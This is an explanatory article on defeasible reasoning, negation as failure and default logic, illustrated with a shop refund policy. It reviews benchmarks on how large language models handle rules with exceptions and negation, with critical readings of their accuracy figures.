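# Why large language models fail on long sets of rules with negation and exceptions

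## Rules with exceptions and how a language model is asked to apply them

In non-monotonic reasoning, which philosophers also call defeasible reasoning, new information can cancel a conclusion that was well founded until then. People reason this way whenever they apply a rule with exceptions, and statutes, insurance policies and company handbooks are full of such rules. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now read these documents and answer questions about a particular case in plain English. Their accuracy depends a good deal on how they handle the exceptions. Logicians and computer scientists began working on the same problem in the 1970s.

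The name comes from a property of ordinary deductive logic. If a conclusion follows from some premises, it still follows when someone adds more premises, and a logic with this property is monotonic. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, write it like this:

If Γ ▷ φ, then Γ ∪ Δ ▷ φ

A theorem proved from some axioms still follows when a mathematician adds another axiom. In a non-monotonic system, a conclusion can follow from a set of sentences and stop following when more are added. In the stock example, we conclude that Tweety flies because birds fly and Tweety is a bird, then withdraw the conclusion when we learn that Tweety is a penguin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) explains that the conclusions of such reasoning hold plausibly or typically, but are not guaranteed to be true even when the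 premises are.

### A refund policy with four rules

Suppose a shop has this policy:

- A purchase is refundable within 30 days.
- An opened item is not refundable.
- A defective item is refundable even if opened.
- A clearance item is never refundable.

A customer wants to return a kettle, and the clerk learns the facts one at a time.

| The clerk learns that the kettle... | Refund? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
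| was a purchase of last week | yes | The 30-day rule applies and nothing known stands in its way |
| is opened | no | The opened-item rule stops the 30-day rule |
| is defective | yes | The defect rule sets the opened-item rule aside |
| came from the clearance shelf | no | The clearance rule beats all the others |

The answer in this table changes three times, even though facts are only added and never withdrawn. Each answer was correct given what the clerk knew at the time. A monotonic system could not change its answer this way, because once it had derived "refundable" from the purchase date, it would have to keep that conclusion whatever else it received.

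The 30-day rule is a default rule, which applies unless an exception does. Being opened is an exception, a condition that stops the default from applying to this kettle. The clearance rule is an override, which takes precedence over another rule when the two conflict. The defect rule makes an exception to an exception, which creates an exception chain (refundable unless opened, unless defective). The words "even if" and "never" establish the ranking among these rules. Other documents rely on general principles for the ranking, such as giving precedence to the more specific rule or the later law.

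### Two kinds of "not"

In the first row of the table, the clerk says yes without knowing whether the kettle is still sealed. The clerk has no sign that it has been opened, so proceeds as if it has not. This is negation as failure, which means treating something as false because it does not follow from the available rules and facts. Explicit negation, by contrast, is a statement that something is false, such as a note from the warehouse that the kettle has not been opened.

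The computer scientist Raymond Reiter illustrated the idea with an airline timetable in *On Reasoning by Default* (1978). Someone who finds no direct Air Canada flight from Vancouver to New York in the timetable concludes that there is none. The timetable lists only the flights that exist, because the flights that do not exist vastly outnumber them. The reader is making the closed-world assumption, which is that whatever is missing from the record is false. Reiter also pointed out that this assumption presumes complete knowledge. If the compilers of the timetable were unsure whether Air Canada flew direct from Vancouver to Chicago and left the entry out, a reader would conclude that it does not, unaware that the compilers were unsure. Similarly, an empty box next to "opened" on a returns form may mean that the kettle is sealed, or that nobody looked.

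### The policy as a formula and as a program

With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the whole policy fits into one Boolean formula:

refundable = within 30 days ∧ (¬opened ∨ defective) ∧ ¬clearance

Four conditions give sixteen possible cases, and the formula is true in three of them. All three are recent purchases that did not come from the clearance shelf: a sealed kettle that works, a sealed one that is defective, and an opened one that is defective.

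Writing the rule as a formula requires deciding whether a defect also lifts the 30-day limit, which the English leaves open. The formula follows the reading in which "even if opened" lifts only the bar on opened items. A customer whose kettle failed after six weeks might instead read the defect rule as a separate right to return the item, which gives the formula ¬clearance ∧ (defective ∨ (within 30 days ∧ ¬opened)). The two formulas give different results only for defective non-clearance items returned after 30 days.

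The formula itself is monotonic. It requires a truth value for every condition, so the purchase date alone yields neither yes nor no. The answer changes because, before applying the formula, someone marks every condition not yet mentioned as "false" and later has to change one of them to "true".

A logic program builds this step into its rules. *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* (Borroto, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025) uses a notation in which a rule has a head on the left, then the sign `:-`, which reads as "if", then a list of conditions. In this notation, `not` stands for negation as failure.

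```
refundable(X) :- within_30_days(X), not blocked(X).
blocked(X)    :- opened(X), not defective(X).
blocked(X)    :- clearance(X).
```

This example adds the facts in the same order as before. Given only `within_30_days(kettle)`, a solver (a program that evaluates formal rules exactly) cannot derive `blocked(kettle)`, so `not blocked(kettle)` holds and the kettle is refundable. Adding `opened(kettle)` makes the middle rule succeed, because the solver still cannot derive `defective(kettle)`, and the kettle is now blocked. Adding `defective(kettle)` makes that rule fail, so the kettle is refundable again. Finally, adding `clearance(kettle)` blocks the kettle by the last rule, whether or not it is defective.

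Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, stated the rule behind `not`: infer that P is false if every possible proof of P fails. He also showed that any negative conclusion reached this way also follows in ordinary logic from a "completed" version of the program, in which the listed rules count as full definitions. Replacing "if" with "if and only if" in the three lines above gives the refund formula. The program is easier to extend than the formula, though. If the shop decides that gift cards are never refundable either, someone only has to add one more line for `blocked`.

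### Default logic and the British Nationality Act

Reiter's 1978 paper also explains why ordinary logic handles exceptions poorly. "All birds fly" contradicts the existence of a penguin that does not fly. Listing the exceptions in the rule, so that every bird that is not a penguin, an ostrich and so on can fly, removes the contradiction, but Reiter observed that the resulting rule is of little use for a bird about which nothing else is known. To conclude that a bird called Tweety can fly, one would first have to prove that she is not a penguin, not an ostrich, and so on for every exception.

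His answer was a new kind of inference rule, which he worked out in a technical report of 1979 and then in a journal article, Reiter (1980), *A Logic for Default Reasoning*. A default in his sense has three parts. Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, call them the prerequisite, the justification and the consequent, and give the example that a university professor normally teaches:

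professor(x) : teaches(x) / teaches(x)

If x is a professor, and it is consistent to suppose that x teaches, then conclude that x teaches. The refund rule takes the same shape:

within 30 days(x) : ¬blocked(x) / refundable(x)

Consistency is the difficult part of the definition, because Reiter required the justification to be consistent with everything one ends up accepting, and that depends on which defaults one has applied. His definition is openly circular. It picks out sets of conclusions that come out unchanged when one tests the defaults against them. He called such a set an extension, and some collections of rules have several extensions or none. The counterpart in answer set programming, a later formal language for rules with `not`, is called an answer set.

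*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) tested this approach on a real law. The Act came into force on 1 January 1983, and that summer Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of its 73 pages into logic without expert legal help. By December, some 150 rules on acquiring citizenship were running on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory, and the group estimated that the complete Act would need about 500. When the system needed a fact about a person, it prompted the user for it.

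Sergot and colleagues had little trouble with exceptions. Section 11(1) of the Act makes certain people citizens "subject to subsection (2)", and subsection (2) excludes some of them unless a further condition holds. They defined a separate predicate, "is prevented by 11.2 from acquiring British citizenship", and added "not prevented" to the conditions of 11(1). The predicate serves the same purpose as `blocked` in the refund program.

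The provision on abandoned babies was harder to encode. Under section 1(2), a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". The program expressed this as a double negative: it must not be the case that the child was *not* born to a qualifying parent. The outer "not" is negation as failure, which holds when nobody has shown the contrary. The inner one has to be ordinary negation. If both were read as failure and the parents were unknown, the program would infer from the lack of proof of a qualifying parent that there was none. The condition would then fail and the baby would get no citizenship, the opposite of what the Act provides. The group got around the problem by asking the user directly for the negative facts, a solution they called "not entirely satisfactory".

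The same provision is a good legal example of non-monotonic reasoning. If the parents are later found, and neither was a citizen or settled in the country at the time of the birth, the conclusion that the child is British must be withdrawn. The drafters do not seem to have foreseen this, because the Act does not cover it.

Sergot and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested the program on a limited number of cases, and they distinguished applying rules mechanically, as it did, from the much harder problem of simulating legal reasoning. The program left vague terms undefined, so it would answer that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. Once there were hundreds of rules, even a minor change could mean restructuring many of them. Still, they expected the method to work for rules without legal force, and they proposed using it for an airline's ticket refund rules, among other things.

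### The same task as text

Someone who puts the refund question to a language model usually skips the translation into logic and puts the policy, the customer's story and the question into one prompt. The model splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then computes a probability for every token that could come next, selects one, appends it to the text and repeats. This procedure doesn't store rules and facts separately, and it has no built-in operation for `not`, although a model may have learned to imitate one. If the customer never mentions whether the kettle is opened, a solver running the program treats "opened" as false every time. A language model may do the same, reply with a question or give a hedged answer, depending on its training and the wording of the prompt.

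Whether a model may write out its reasoning before it answers can affect its accuracy. Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 28 models on 20 patterns of default reasoning, and in one condition they told the models to reply with only "yes" or "no". A model that follows this instruction has to decide the whole case while computing its first token. In other setups, the model writes intermediate text first, either because the prompt asks for it (chain of thought) or because its developer trained it to do so (reasoning mode). It can then note that the kettle is opened, that this normally rules out a refund, and that the defect changes matters. Each note, including any mistaken one, becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next token. Kirkpatrick and Sterken report that among models that scored above 75% when answering directly, asking for chain of thought lowered accuracy by 11.14%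 on average, with large differences between models. Their paper dates from August 2025 and tests models such as GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B, so the figure can't be applied to the models of late 2026. It does show that writing out reasoning doesn't always improve accuracy on this kind of task.

Getting from the prompt to the right answer involves three jobs, and tests often mix them.

Finding means picking out the rules that are relevant to the case. This is trivial with four rules, but in a long handbook the clearance rule may come thirty pages after the refund section. Missing an exception also does more harm than missing an ordinary rule. Applying means deciding whether a single rule's conditions hold, such as whether 4 April is within 30 days of 3 March (it is not) or whether a dented lid makes a kettle defective. Combining means working out which of the separate results prevails.

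A test that records only the final yes or no does not show which of these jobs a model failed at. A model that grants the refund in the last row of the table may have overlooked the clearance rule, failed to connect a "final sale" sticker with clearance, or ranked the defect rule too high. Each fault has a different remedy. Such a test can also miss faults entirely, because a model that ignores both the defect rule and the clearance rule will still correctly refuse the refund on the grounds that the kettle is opened.

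*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested models on exception chains and argued that the errors could not be retrieval failures, because each prompt contained the legislation in full. But a model can still overlook a clause in its prompt, so some of the errors the paper attributes to faulty reasoning may be failures to find the relevant clause.

Their results are more useful for understanding brittleness. A model is brittle when it gets one version of a problem right but fails on a version that is slightly longer, reordered or reworded. Moving the clearance rule to the top of the refund policy, adding ten rules about gift cards or writing "seal broken" for "opened" should not change any answer about the kettle. In March 2026 Simpson and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an invented statute on certifying spacecraft, and it answered 61 of 68 cases correctly. All seven errors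 were wrongful rejections. Chance does not explain them, because ten further runs on each of the seven cases produced no correct answers. The researchers then kept the statute and cases the same but changed the prompt to direct the model to evaluate each exemption independently. Wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but wrongful approvals rose from zero to twenty, and accuracy dropped from 89.7% to 64.7%.

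A month later, most of the original errors had disappeared, although the model name was the same and no update had been announced. The error rate on the spacecraft cases had fallen from about 10% to 1.5%, and GPT-5.4's accuracy on a set of insurance cases had risen from 96.6% to 100% with an identical prompt. Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, which builds a rule engine, and they present these shifts as a reason to prefer one. They also designed the cases, and newer models have since replaced both of those tested. Even so, the large drop in accuracy after a change of prompt is hard to dismiss, since the model had been right about nine times in ten.

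## Withdrawing a default conclusion when an exception appears

The simplest non-monotonic step involves a general rule, a case that falls under it, and a fact that cancels the conclusion. In the refund example, the clerk learns that the kettle has been opened. The clerk should then withdraw only the conclusion that this kettle is refundable. The 30-day rule still holds, and the next customer can still return a sealed toaster.

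When an exception appears, a language model can wrongly keep the default conclusion, or it can withdraw too much, for instance by abandoning the rule or by applying the exception for one opened kettle to other people's purchases. Researchers have found both errors, sometimes in the same model, and a test that checks for only one of them can make a model seem better than it is.

### Giving up the rule along with the conclusion

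An early test was *LogicNMR* (Xiu, Xiao and Liu, 2022). An existing dataset mixed default reasoning with common sense, which made it hard to tell what a model was relying on. *LogicNMR* therefore states the default rules explicitly and adds new facts over several rounds. Language models fine-tuned on the task answered more than 94.4% of the questions correctly, but they did much worse on tests of generalization and of tracing an answer back to its proof. Some of the high score probably came from familiarity with the form of the questions.

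Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024), in *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, tested chat models without extra training. They used generics, which are sentences such as "Birds fly" that state a rule without "all" or "most". A generic stays true despite exceptions, such as birds that don't fly. The conversation already contained a "yes" to "Birds fly" when the researchers told the model that penguins don't fly and asked again whether "Birds fly" was true.

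Agreement fell significantly for all seven models. On abstract sentences, such as "Birds have property P" followed by "Eagles do not have property P", it fell to zero for four of them (Llama 2, Mixtral, Starling and WizardLM). But agreement also fell when the added sentence supported the rule, as "Owls fly" does. Mixtral's agreement on the abstract sentences dropped below 10% after a supporting example. Even an unrelated remark, such as one about cutting grass with a hoe, brought four models below 50% on everyday sentences. After unrelated remarks, only OpenHermes stayed above 85% on both everyday and abstract sentences.

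Leidinger and colleagues describe the models' response to exceptions as consistent with human non-monotonic reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with their own introduction, in which a classical reasoner rejects "Birds fly" on learning about penguins, while people still accept it. By that standard, the models acted as if "Birds fly" meant "All birds fly". Their responses to unrelated remarks suggest an even simpler explanation, that they tended to change their answer whenever someone added a sentence and repeated the question. All seven were medium-sized open models from 2023, so the figures apply only to that generation.

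### Reading a default rule as a strict one

The August 2025 study by Kirkpatrick and Sterken is broader. It uses 20 patterns, each a template for a short argument, with 20 everyday examples and a matching set about invented creatures such as "zarpies". In the most basic pattern, dogs have tails and David is a dog, so we can infer that David has a tail. Another adds a fact that contradicts the conclusion: birds fly and Tweety is a bird, but Tweety doesn't fly. A third tests whether an exception for one individual is wrongly applied to another: dogs have tails, David and Chuck are dogs, and Chuck has no tail, but it is still reasonable to infer that David has one.

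The researchers ranked the 28 models on 15 kinds of inference where the right answer is uncontroversial (logicians disagree about some of the others). Claude 3 Opus scored highest with 96.51%, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 96.01%. Code Llama 34B came last with 6.48%. Guessing on these yes-or-no questions would give 50%, so Code Llama's errors must have been systematic. Larger models did not always score higher. The 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 scored 92.69%, and the 27-billion-parameter version scored 86.37%. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

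The averages for individual patterns are more informative about exceptions. Across all 28 models, 87% of answers were correct in the easy case where the premises denied the conclusion outright, as with Tweety. The average was 59% for the question about David's tail. The models were better at applying an exception than at limiting it to the individual it concerned.

Kirkpatrick and Sterken also read the wrong answers that three models gave when asked to explain their reasoning, to find out why chain of thought had lowered many scores. Two errors stand out. Models treated default rules as strict, so that any exception became a counterexample, and they rejected default inferences because the conclusion was not certain. Gemini 1.5 Flash made both errors in one answer. Given that hummingbirds drink nectar, that Frank and Henry are hummingbirds, that Frank doesn't drink nectar, and that Henry is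 quick, it was asked whether one could *defeasibly* infer that Henry drinks nectar. It wrote that Frank's case "contradicts the general statement". It then said that Henry likely drinks nectar but that the inference could be false, and answered "no", even though a defeasible inference allows for that possibility.

In a further experiment using the same arguments, the researchers asked models three questions: whether a conclusion followed defeasibly from "Dogs have a tail" (yes), deductively from the same sentence (no, since some dogs may lack one), and deductively from "All dogs have a tail" (yes). For the basic pattern, average accuracy was 80.5%, 25.1% and 74.8% respectively, and most models apparently answered "yes" to all three.

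Across eight patterns, models that did better on the defeasible questions tended to do worse at recognizing that the same inference is not a proof (correlation −0.65). This casts some doubt on the high scores in the main test. A model that misreads "Dogs have a tail" as "All dogs have a tail" will still correctly conclude that David, a dog, has a tail, so the mistake shows only when the model is told of a dog without one.

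Kirkpatrick and Sterken found no general weakness with negation, although an earlier benchmark, LogicBench, had found that models struggle with it. Most models that scored above 90% overall handled negated premises well, while weaker models' results varied from pattern to pattern. Gemini 1.5 Flash did well on some patterns with negation and badly on others. Arguments with more than three premises did not lower the best models' scores, but even these had only four or five short sentences, so the result is weak evidence about how models would handle a handbook. The wording of a question did affect scores. Kirkpatrick and Sterken rephrased the question about David's tail in several ways, and scores on one version did not correlate with the original scores.

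### Telling relevant facts from irrelevant ones

A new fact can also make a conclusion more or less likely without overturning it. *Evaluating Defeasible Reasoning in LLMs with DEFREASING* (Allaway and McKeown, 2025) tests this with 94,671 questions built from 8,726 generic statements about animals. In one example, cats sleep in trees and a Wumox is a cat, which suggests that Wumoxes sleep in trees. The model then receives another fact and must choose between "more likely", "less likely" and "it has no impact".

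| Added information | Expected effect on "Wumoxes sleep in trees" |
|---|---|
| Leopards are cats, and they sleep in trees | more likely |
| Koalas are not cats, and they sleep in trees | more likely |
| Cheetahs are cats, and they do not sleep in trees | less likely |
| Dogs are not cats, and they do not sleep in trees | no impact |
| Cats sleep in beds | no impact |

None of these facts requires withdrawing the conclusion. In another version, the Wumox is a cheetah, and cheetahs, though cats, do not sleep in trees. This more specific information takes precedence, so the conclusion must be withdrawn. Several of the 12 models almost always answered correctly that the new information made the conclusion less likely. The 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 were right more than 99.9% of the time and GPT-4o 99.4%, compared with 41% for Llama 2.

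These results look less impressive next to the rest of the test. The best overall F1 score was about 0.64 out of 1. F1 combines the share of a label's cases that a model finds with how often the model is right when it uses that label, and here it is averaged over the three labels. Llama 3 had the top score, yet it almost never recognized irrelevant information, with 0.01% correct on questions like the one about dogs and 2.1% on questions like the one about beds. On a smaller set built from 200 generics, GPT-4 was right about irrelevant information at least 99.8% of the time, but it was right on only 1% of questions like the one about leopards, where "more likely" was the expected answer. Both models heavily favored certain labels, which gave them excellent scores where those labels were correct.

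GPT-4's answer about leopards is defensible, though. In default logic, the conclusion about Wumoxes already follows from the rule about cats, and another cat that obeys the rule adds nothing. Allaway and McKeown based their labels partly on psychological studies of how people judge such arguments. They also asked people to answer 390 of the questions, and the answers matched the labels 79% of the time. Excluding the questions that resemble the koala and cheetah examples raised agreement to 96%, so people do seem to find the leopards relevant.

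### One fact at a time

The most recent of these tests, *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, August 2026), is also the closest to the clerk's situation, because the facts arrive in sequence. Its program generates conversations about invented things. In a simplified version, a model reads that tools are generally made of titanium and that the Zibber is a tool, and must judge whether the Zibber is made of titanium. The next message might add that the Zibber is an exception, or that it has some unrelated property. The model must judge again after each message, and earlier facts stay in force.

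The invented names keep a model from relying on what it remembers about penguins, and they didn't distort the results much. In a separate check of seven models, using real names instead hardly changed scores on default reasoning, although all seven models improved on questions about branching families of categories.

A second program computes the correct answer after every message. It discards facts unrelated to the question, follows the remaining rules step by step, and lets more specific information override more general information. If two sources conflict and neither is more specific, the answer is "unknown". Using a program instead of human judgment avoids the disputes over koalas and leopards, but it makes every label depend on the program's conventions.

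The main set has 900 conversations with 18,390 questions. A third of the conversations test chains of default rules, and the others test inheritance, where a property passes from a category to its subcategories unless something blocks it. Half of each kind are easy and half are hard. An easy chain of default rules has 5 to 10 properties and two or three objects, while a hard one has 10 to 20 properties and four to six objects. The models had to reply with a single word. GPT-5.1's accuracy was 64.3% on the easy default-rule conversations and 55.1% on the hard ones. On inheritance through branching categories, its accuracy fell from 96.6% to 80.3% between the easy and hard conversations.

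Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a model has trouble with exceptions in particular. For this, Sadhu and colleagues selected the turns where a model had just answered "yes" and compared two kinds of new fact, those that support the conclusion and those that defeat it:

bias gap = accuracy after supporting facts − accuracy after defeating facts

A gap of 0 means that the model handles both equally well. GPT-5.1's gap on default rules is 0.970 − 0.035 = 0.935. It correctly moved from "yes" to "no" on only 3.5% of the turns that required it. The table gives the results on default rules for some of the models.

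| Model | Correct after a supporting fact | Correct after a defeating fact | Bias gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 30.7% | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.7% | 14.9% | 0.55 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.4% | 90.7% | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning mode | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.01 |

Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias, after the human tendency to accept evidence that fits one's beliefs and resist evidence that doesn't. Their formula can't show that a model has this tendency, because a program with no beliefs could get the maximum gap of 1 by always printing "yes". It would answer correctly after every supporting fact and incorrectly after every defeating one.

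GPT-5.1 did often withdraw its "yes" in the inheritance conversations, where it answered correctly after 71.2% of the defeating facts. GPT-5-mini answered correctly after 99.7%. Sadhu and colleagues attribute the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of conversation to the default-rule ones being more varied, with conflicts between sources of differing reliability and irrelevant facts worded to mislead.

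The instructions may have contributed too. The inheritance prompt included instructions to answer "no" if something explicitly blocked the property and "unknown" if the answer couldn't be determined. The prompt for default rules only listed "yes", "no" and "unknown" as options for whether the information supported the hypothesis. Suppose a model learns that the Zibber is an exception to the rule about titanium. It no longer has a reason to conclude that the Zibber is titanium, but it hasn't been told that the Zibber is made of anything else. "Unknown" would be a reasonable answer, but it is scored as an error, as is a "yes" that ignores the exception.

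Judging by another measure, this may have happened with GPT-5-mini. Sadhu and colleagues counted how often a model ended on its original answer when the correct answer had changed between the first and last questions about a hypothesis. GPT-5-mini did so only 2.0% of the time, which is surprisingly low for a model that failed four out of five individual revisions. The figure for GPT-5.1 was 43.3%, so ambiguous instructions are unlikely to account for all of its errors.

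### Recognizing an exception without acting on it

In the default-rule conversations, the models also had to say whether each new fact strengthened the hypothesis, weakened it or had no effect. GPT-5-mini correctly labeled 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening, but gave the correct new answer on only 20.3% of the same turns. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%. The models often recognized that a fact weakened the hypothesis but failed to change their answer accordingly, a pattern Sadhu and colleagues call "know-but-don't-output".

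The models gave their yes-or-no answer first and labeled the fact afterwards, so the label may not show what they "knew" when they answered. To test this, the researchers reversed the order of the two questions for six open models. If the models had worked out the fact's effect before answering in the original order, their labels should have been about as accurate in the new order.

The models were much less accurate in most cases. Gemma-4-31B's rate of correct "weakening" labels dropped from 97.0% to 26.4%, Gemma-4-12B's from 88.7% to 20.9%, and Qwen3-32B's from 80.3% to 41.4%. The models also labeled supporting facts less accurately. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that a good part of the original accuracy came from having answered the other question first. A model that has just switched to "no" needs little further reasoning to label the new fact as weakening.

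That explanation fits the Gemma models, which usually switched to "no", but not GPT-5-mini, which usually didn't switch and still labeled the facts correctly. The reversed test didn't include either GPT model, so GPT-5-mini's 95.4% could come from recognizing the exceptions or from an unmeasured effect of question order.

Reversing the order, so that the models assessed the new fact before answering, did not reduce the bias gap in this experiment. The gap stayed about the same for Gemma-4-31B and grew for the other five models, from 0.67 to 0.82 for Qwen3-32B. A mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 had no gap in the original order but had one of 0.26 after the reversal.

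### Negative wording that changes nothing

Some updates seem to weaken a conclusion that has already failed. If the kettle came from the clearance shelf, it can't be refunded, so an open box makes no difference. In the DeReLab conversations, the correct label for such an update is "no effect", but Llama-3.1-70B labeled 83.9% of them as weakening and Qwen3-32B labeled 78.6% that way. GPT-5.1 made the same error on 12.5% of them and GPT-5-mini on 7.1%.

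Some of these labels may not be reasoning errors, since a person might say that a second objection weakens a case further. The inheritance conversations are a stricter check, because a negative statement about a neighboring category should leave the answer at "yes", just as a rule against returning gift cards doesn't stop someone from returning a kettle. Llama-3.1-70B wrongly switched to "no" on only 6.2% of these turns and Qwen3-32B on 3.6%, so neither was reacting to every "not". The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B switched on 40.8%.

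Llama-3.1-8B made both kinds of error. In the inheritance conversations, it gave the right answer after only 25.5% of the facts that should have changed its answer. In the easy conversations with branching categories, it switched to a wrong answer after 36.2% of the irrelevant updates. Making such a model revise its answers more readily would fix some of its mistakes but also lead to more unnecessary revisions.

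### Qwen3-32B with and without reasoning mode

Qwen3-32B can run with or without a reasoning mode, which allows a comparison within one model. With the mode on, its accuracy after defeating facts in the default-rule conversations rose from 30.7% to 87.3%, and the bias gap nearly disappeared. The share of cases where the correct answer changed but the model kept a wrong original answer to the end fell from 48.3% to 3.2%. On inheritance, accuracy after defeating facts rose from 62.3% to 90.8%.

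Accuracy after supporting facts on default rules, however, fell from 97.6% to 88.1%, so the gap closed partly because the model got worse at the easier task. The overall gain was still large, in contrast to the losses that Kirkpatrick and Sterken saw when they asked older models for chain of thought. The gain also shows that the model could give the expected answers despite the vague instructions for default rules.

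One model is weak evidence for a general claim, and the other results do not fully support it. GPT-5-mini is also a reasoning model, and its gap on default rules was 0.67. Gemma-4-31B got 90.7% of the defeating facts right with no reasoning mode. Sadhu and colleagues tested only GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-32B with reasoning enabled, a limit they acknowledge. GPT-5.1's 3.5% comes from a run without reasoning, so it should not be used to judge what the reasoning models of late 2026 can do.

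Sadhu and colleagues did not test people either. A careful reader might also answer "unknown" when told only that the Zibber is an exception, or lose track of a hard conversation with 20 properties and six invented objects. On Allaway and McKeown's much shorter questions, people's answers differed from the official labels about a fifth of the time.

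## Negation and the direction of if-then rules

Researchers have tested language models on several different tasks under the single name "negation". A rulebook can contain at least four kinds:

- A negated fact states that something is false in this case: the kettle is not opened.
- A negated condition belongs to a rule, which applies only when something is false: if an item is not opened, refund it.
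- A prohibition tells someone not to do something: do not refund clearance items.
- Negation as failure treats something as false because nothing shows that it is true.

Suppose a second shop has only two rules. Rule 1 is "If an item is not opened, refund it", and Rule 2 is "Do not refund clearance items". Mistaking one kind of negation for another changes what the clerk does or concludes.

| The clerk finds that... | One reading | Another reading |
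|---|---|---|
| the form for an ordinary kettle leaves "opened" blank | Rule 1 needs a negated fact, so check the kettle first | Rule 1 uses negation as failure, so refund it |
| an ordinary kettle is opened | "Not opened" is a condition, so Rule 1 doesn't apply and nothing forbids a refund | Rule 1 prohibits refunds for opened items, so refuse |
| a colleague refunded a toaster | Rule 2 is a prohibition, which the colleague may have broken, so the toaster may be a clearance item | Rule 2 describes what happens in the shop, so the toaster was not a clearance item |

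A careless reader could also take the words "not opened" in Rule 1 as information about the kettle and refund one that is open.

### Which conclusions an if-then rule allows

In a rule of the form "if A, then B", A is the antecedent and B is the consequent. A further fact can affirm or deny either of them, which gives four possible arguments. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (Kean and Boix-Adsera, 2026) sets them out in a grid like the one below. The example uses the strict rule "if an item is from the clearance shelf, its receipt has a 'final sale' stamp".

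| Argument | Further fact | Conclusion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | The kettle is from the clearance shelf | Its receipt has the stamp | yes |
| Modus tollens | The receipt has no stamp | The kettle is not from the clearance shelf | yes |
| Affirming the consequent | The receipt has the stamp | The kettle is from the clearance shelf | no |
| Denying the antecedent | The kettle is not from the clearance shelf | Its receipt has no stamp | no |

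Both invalid arguments fail because the shop may also stamp receipts for other goods. Modus tollens amounts to applying the rule's contrapositive, "if a receipt has no stamp, the item is not from the clearance shelf". For a strict rule, the contrapositive means the same thing as the rule.

Denying the antecedent is sometimes correct in practice. If Rule 1 gives the only way to get a refund, the clerk in the second row of the table is right to refuse one for an opened kettle. Clark's completion, which replaces "if" with "if and only if", makes the same assumption. A test that marks this inference wrong therefore has to make clear that other rules may exist.

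Default rules do not have reliable contrapositives. Suppose a shop sells 1,000 items and customers return 30. The default "if an item is purchased, the customer normally keeps it" is correct 97% of the time, but its contrapositive, "if a customer returns an item, it was normally not purchased", is wrong for all 30 returns. The contrapositive of a strict rule "if A, then B" always holds because the rule has no exceptions, whereas under a default rule the things that lack B may all be exceptions. Defaults in Reiter's logic only run from prerequisite to conclusion, so a default does not allow the inference that its prerequisite is false when its conclusion is false.

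Because of this difference, a test built on strict logic can mark a reasonable answer wrong. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) gives this example of a valid argument: all first-year students are required to submit assignments, Mia is not required to, so Mia is not a first-year student. But if the university exempts students who are ill, Mia could be a first-year student with an exemption, and a model could reasonably reject the argument.

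### Early models that ignored "not"

*Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) tested models by having them complete negated statements of fact. A model that completes "Ibuprofen isn't a type of" with "medicine" has ignored the negation. Within the GPT-neo family, the smallest model, with 125 million parameters, made the fewest errors. The paper linked the larger models' worse results to their tendency to memorize more of their training data. A model that has often seen "ibuprofen" near "medicine" is more likely to produce "medicine" even after "isn't".

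*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that training models to follow instructions reduced the problem. It also describes a 2023 collection of about 400,000 sentences on which models relied on superficial cues. Fine-tuning on the task helped but did not fully solve the problem.

*Revealing the Unwritten* (2023) found that for some models, a "do not" instruction made the unwanted words more likely. The paper examined the probabilities of several candidate words instead of only the top one.

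### LogicBench and the cost of negated premises

*LogicBench* (2024) tested inference rules rather than single sentences. It covered 25 patterns from classical and default reasoning, with 20 short stories for each. It tested GPT-4, ChatGPT, Gemini Pro, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B with chain-of-thought prompts and concluded that the models had particular trouble with negated premises and longer rules.

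Three of the patterns, called dilemmas, allow a fairly direct comparison because each combines two if-then rules with an "or" statement. In the constructive dilemma, at least one antecedent is true, so at least one consequent is true. The destructive dilemma works backwards from the consequents. At least one of them is false, so at least one antecedent is false. The bidirectional dilemma uses one rule in each direction. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on yes-or-no questions where the right answer was "yes", and on multiple-choice questions. The general versions use rules about everyone or everything.

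| Pattern | Negated parts in the "or" premise | "Yes" questions | "Yes" questions, general rules | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, general rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive dilemma | 0 | 66.1% | 74.7% | 100% | 91.7% |
| Bidirectional dilemma | 1 | 59.1% | 66.7% | 83.3% | 91.7% |
| Destructive dilemma | 2 | 42.4% | 54.6% | 88.3% | 93.3% |

On the yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell with each added negation. But models also had to apply the rules backwards more often, so the table doesn't show how much of the decline came from "not" and how much from direction. The decline mostly disappeared on multiple-choice questions about the same stories. Choosing the only sensible option out of four is easier than deciding whether a long "at least one of the following" statement must be true.

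Other results also suggest that wording affects accuracy. GPT-4 answered 59.1% of the "yes" questions correctly for modus tollens with a rule about a particular person, but 100% for modus tollens with a general rule. It scored only 60.7% on the trivial step from "p or q" to "q or p", which has no negation. On the patterns with rules about a particular person, three graduate students answered 84.2% of a sample of the "yes" questions correctly, while GPT-4 averaged 64.0%.

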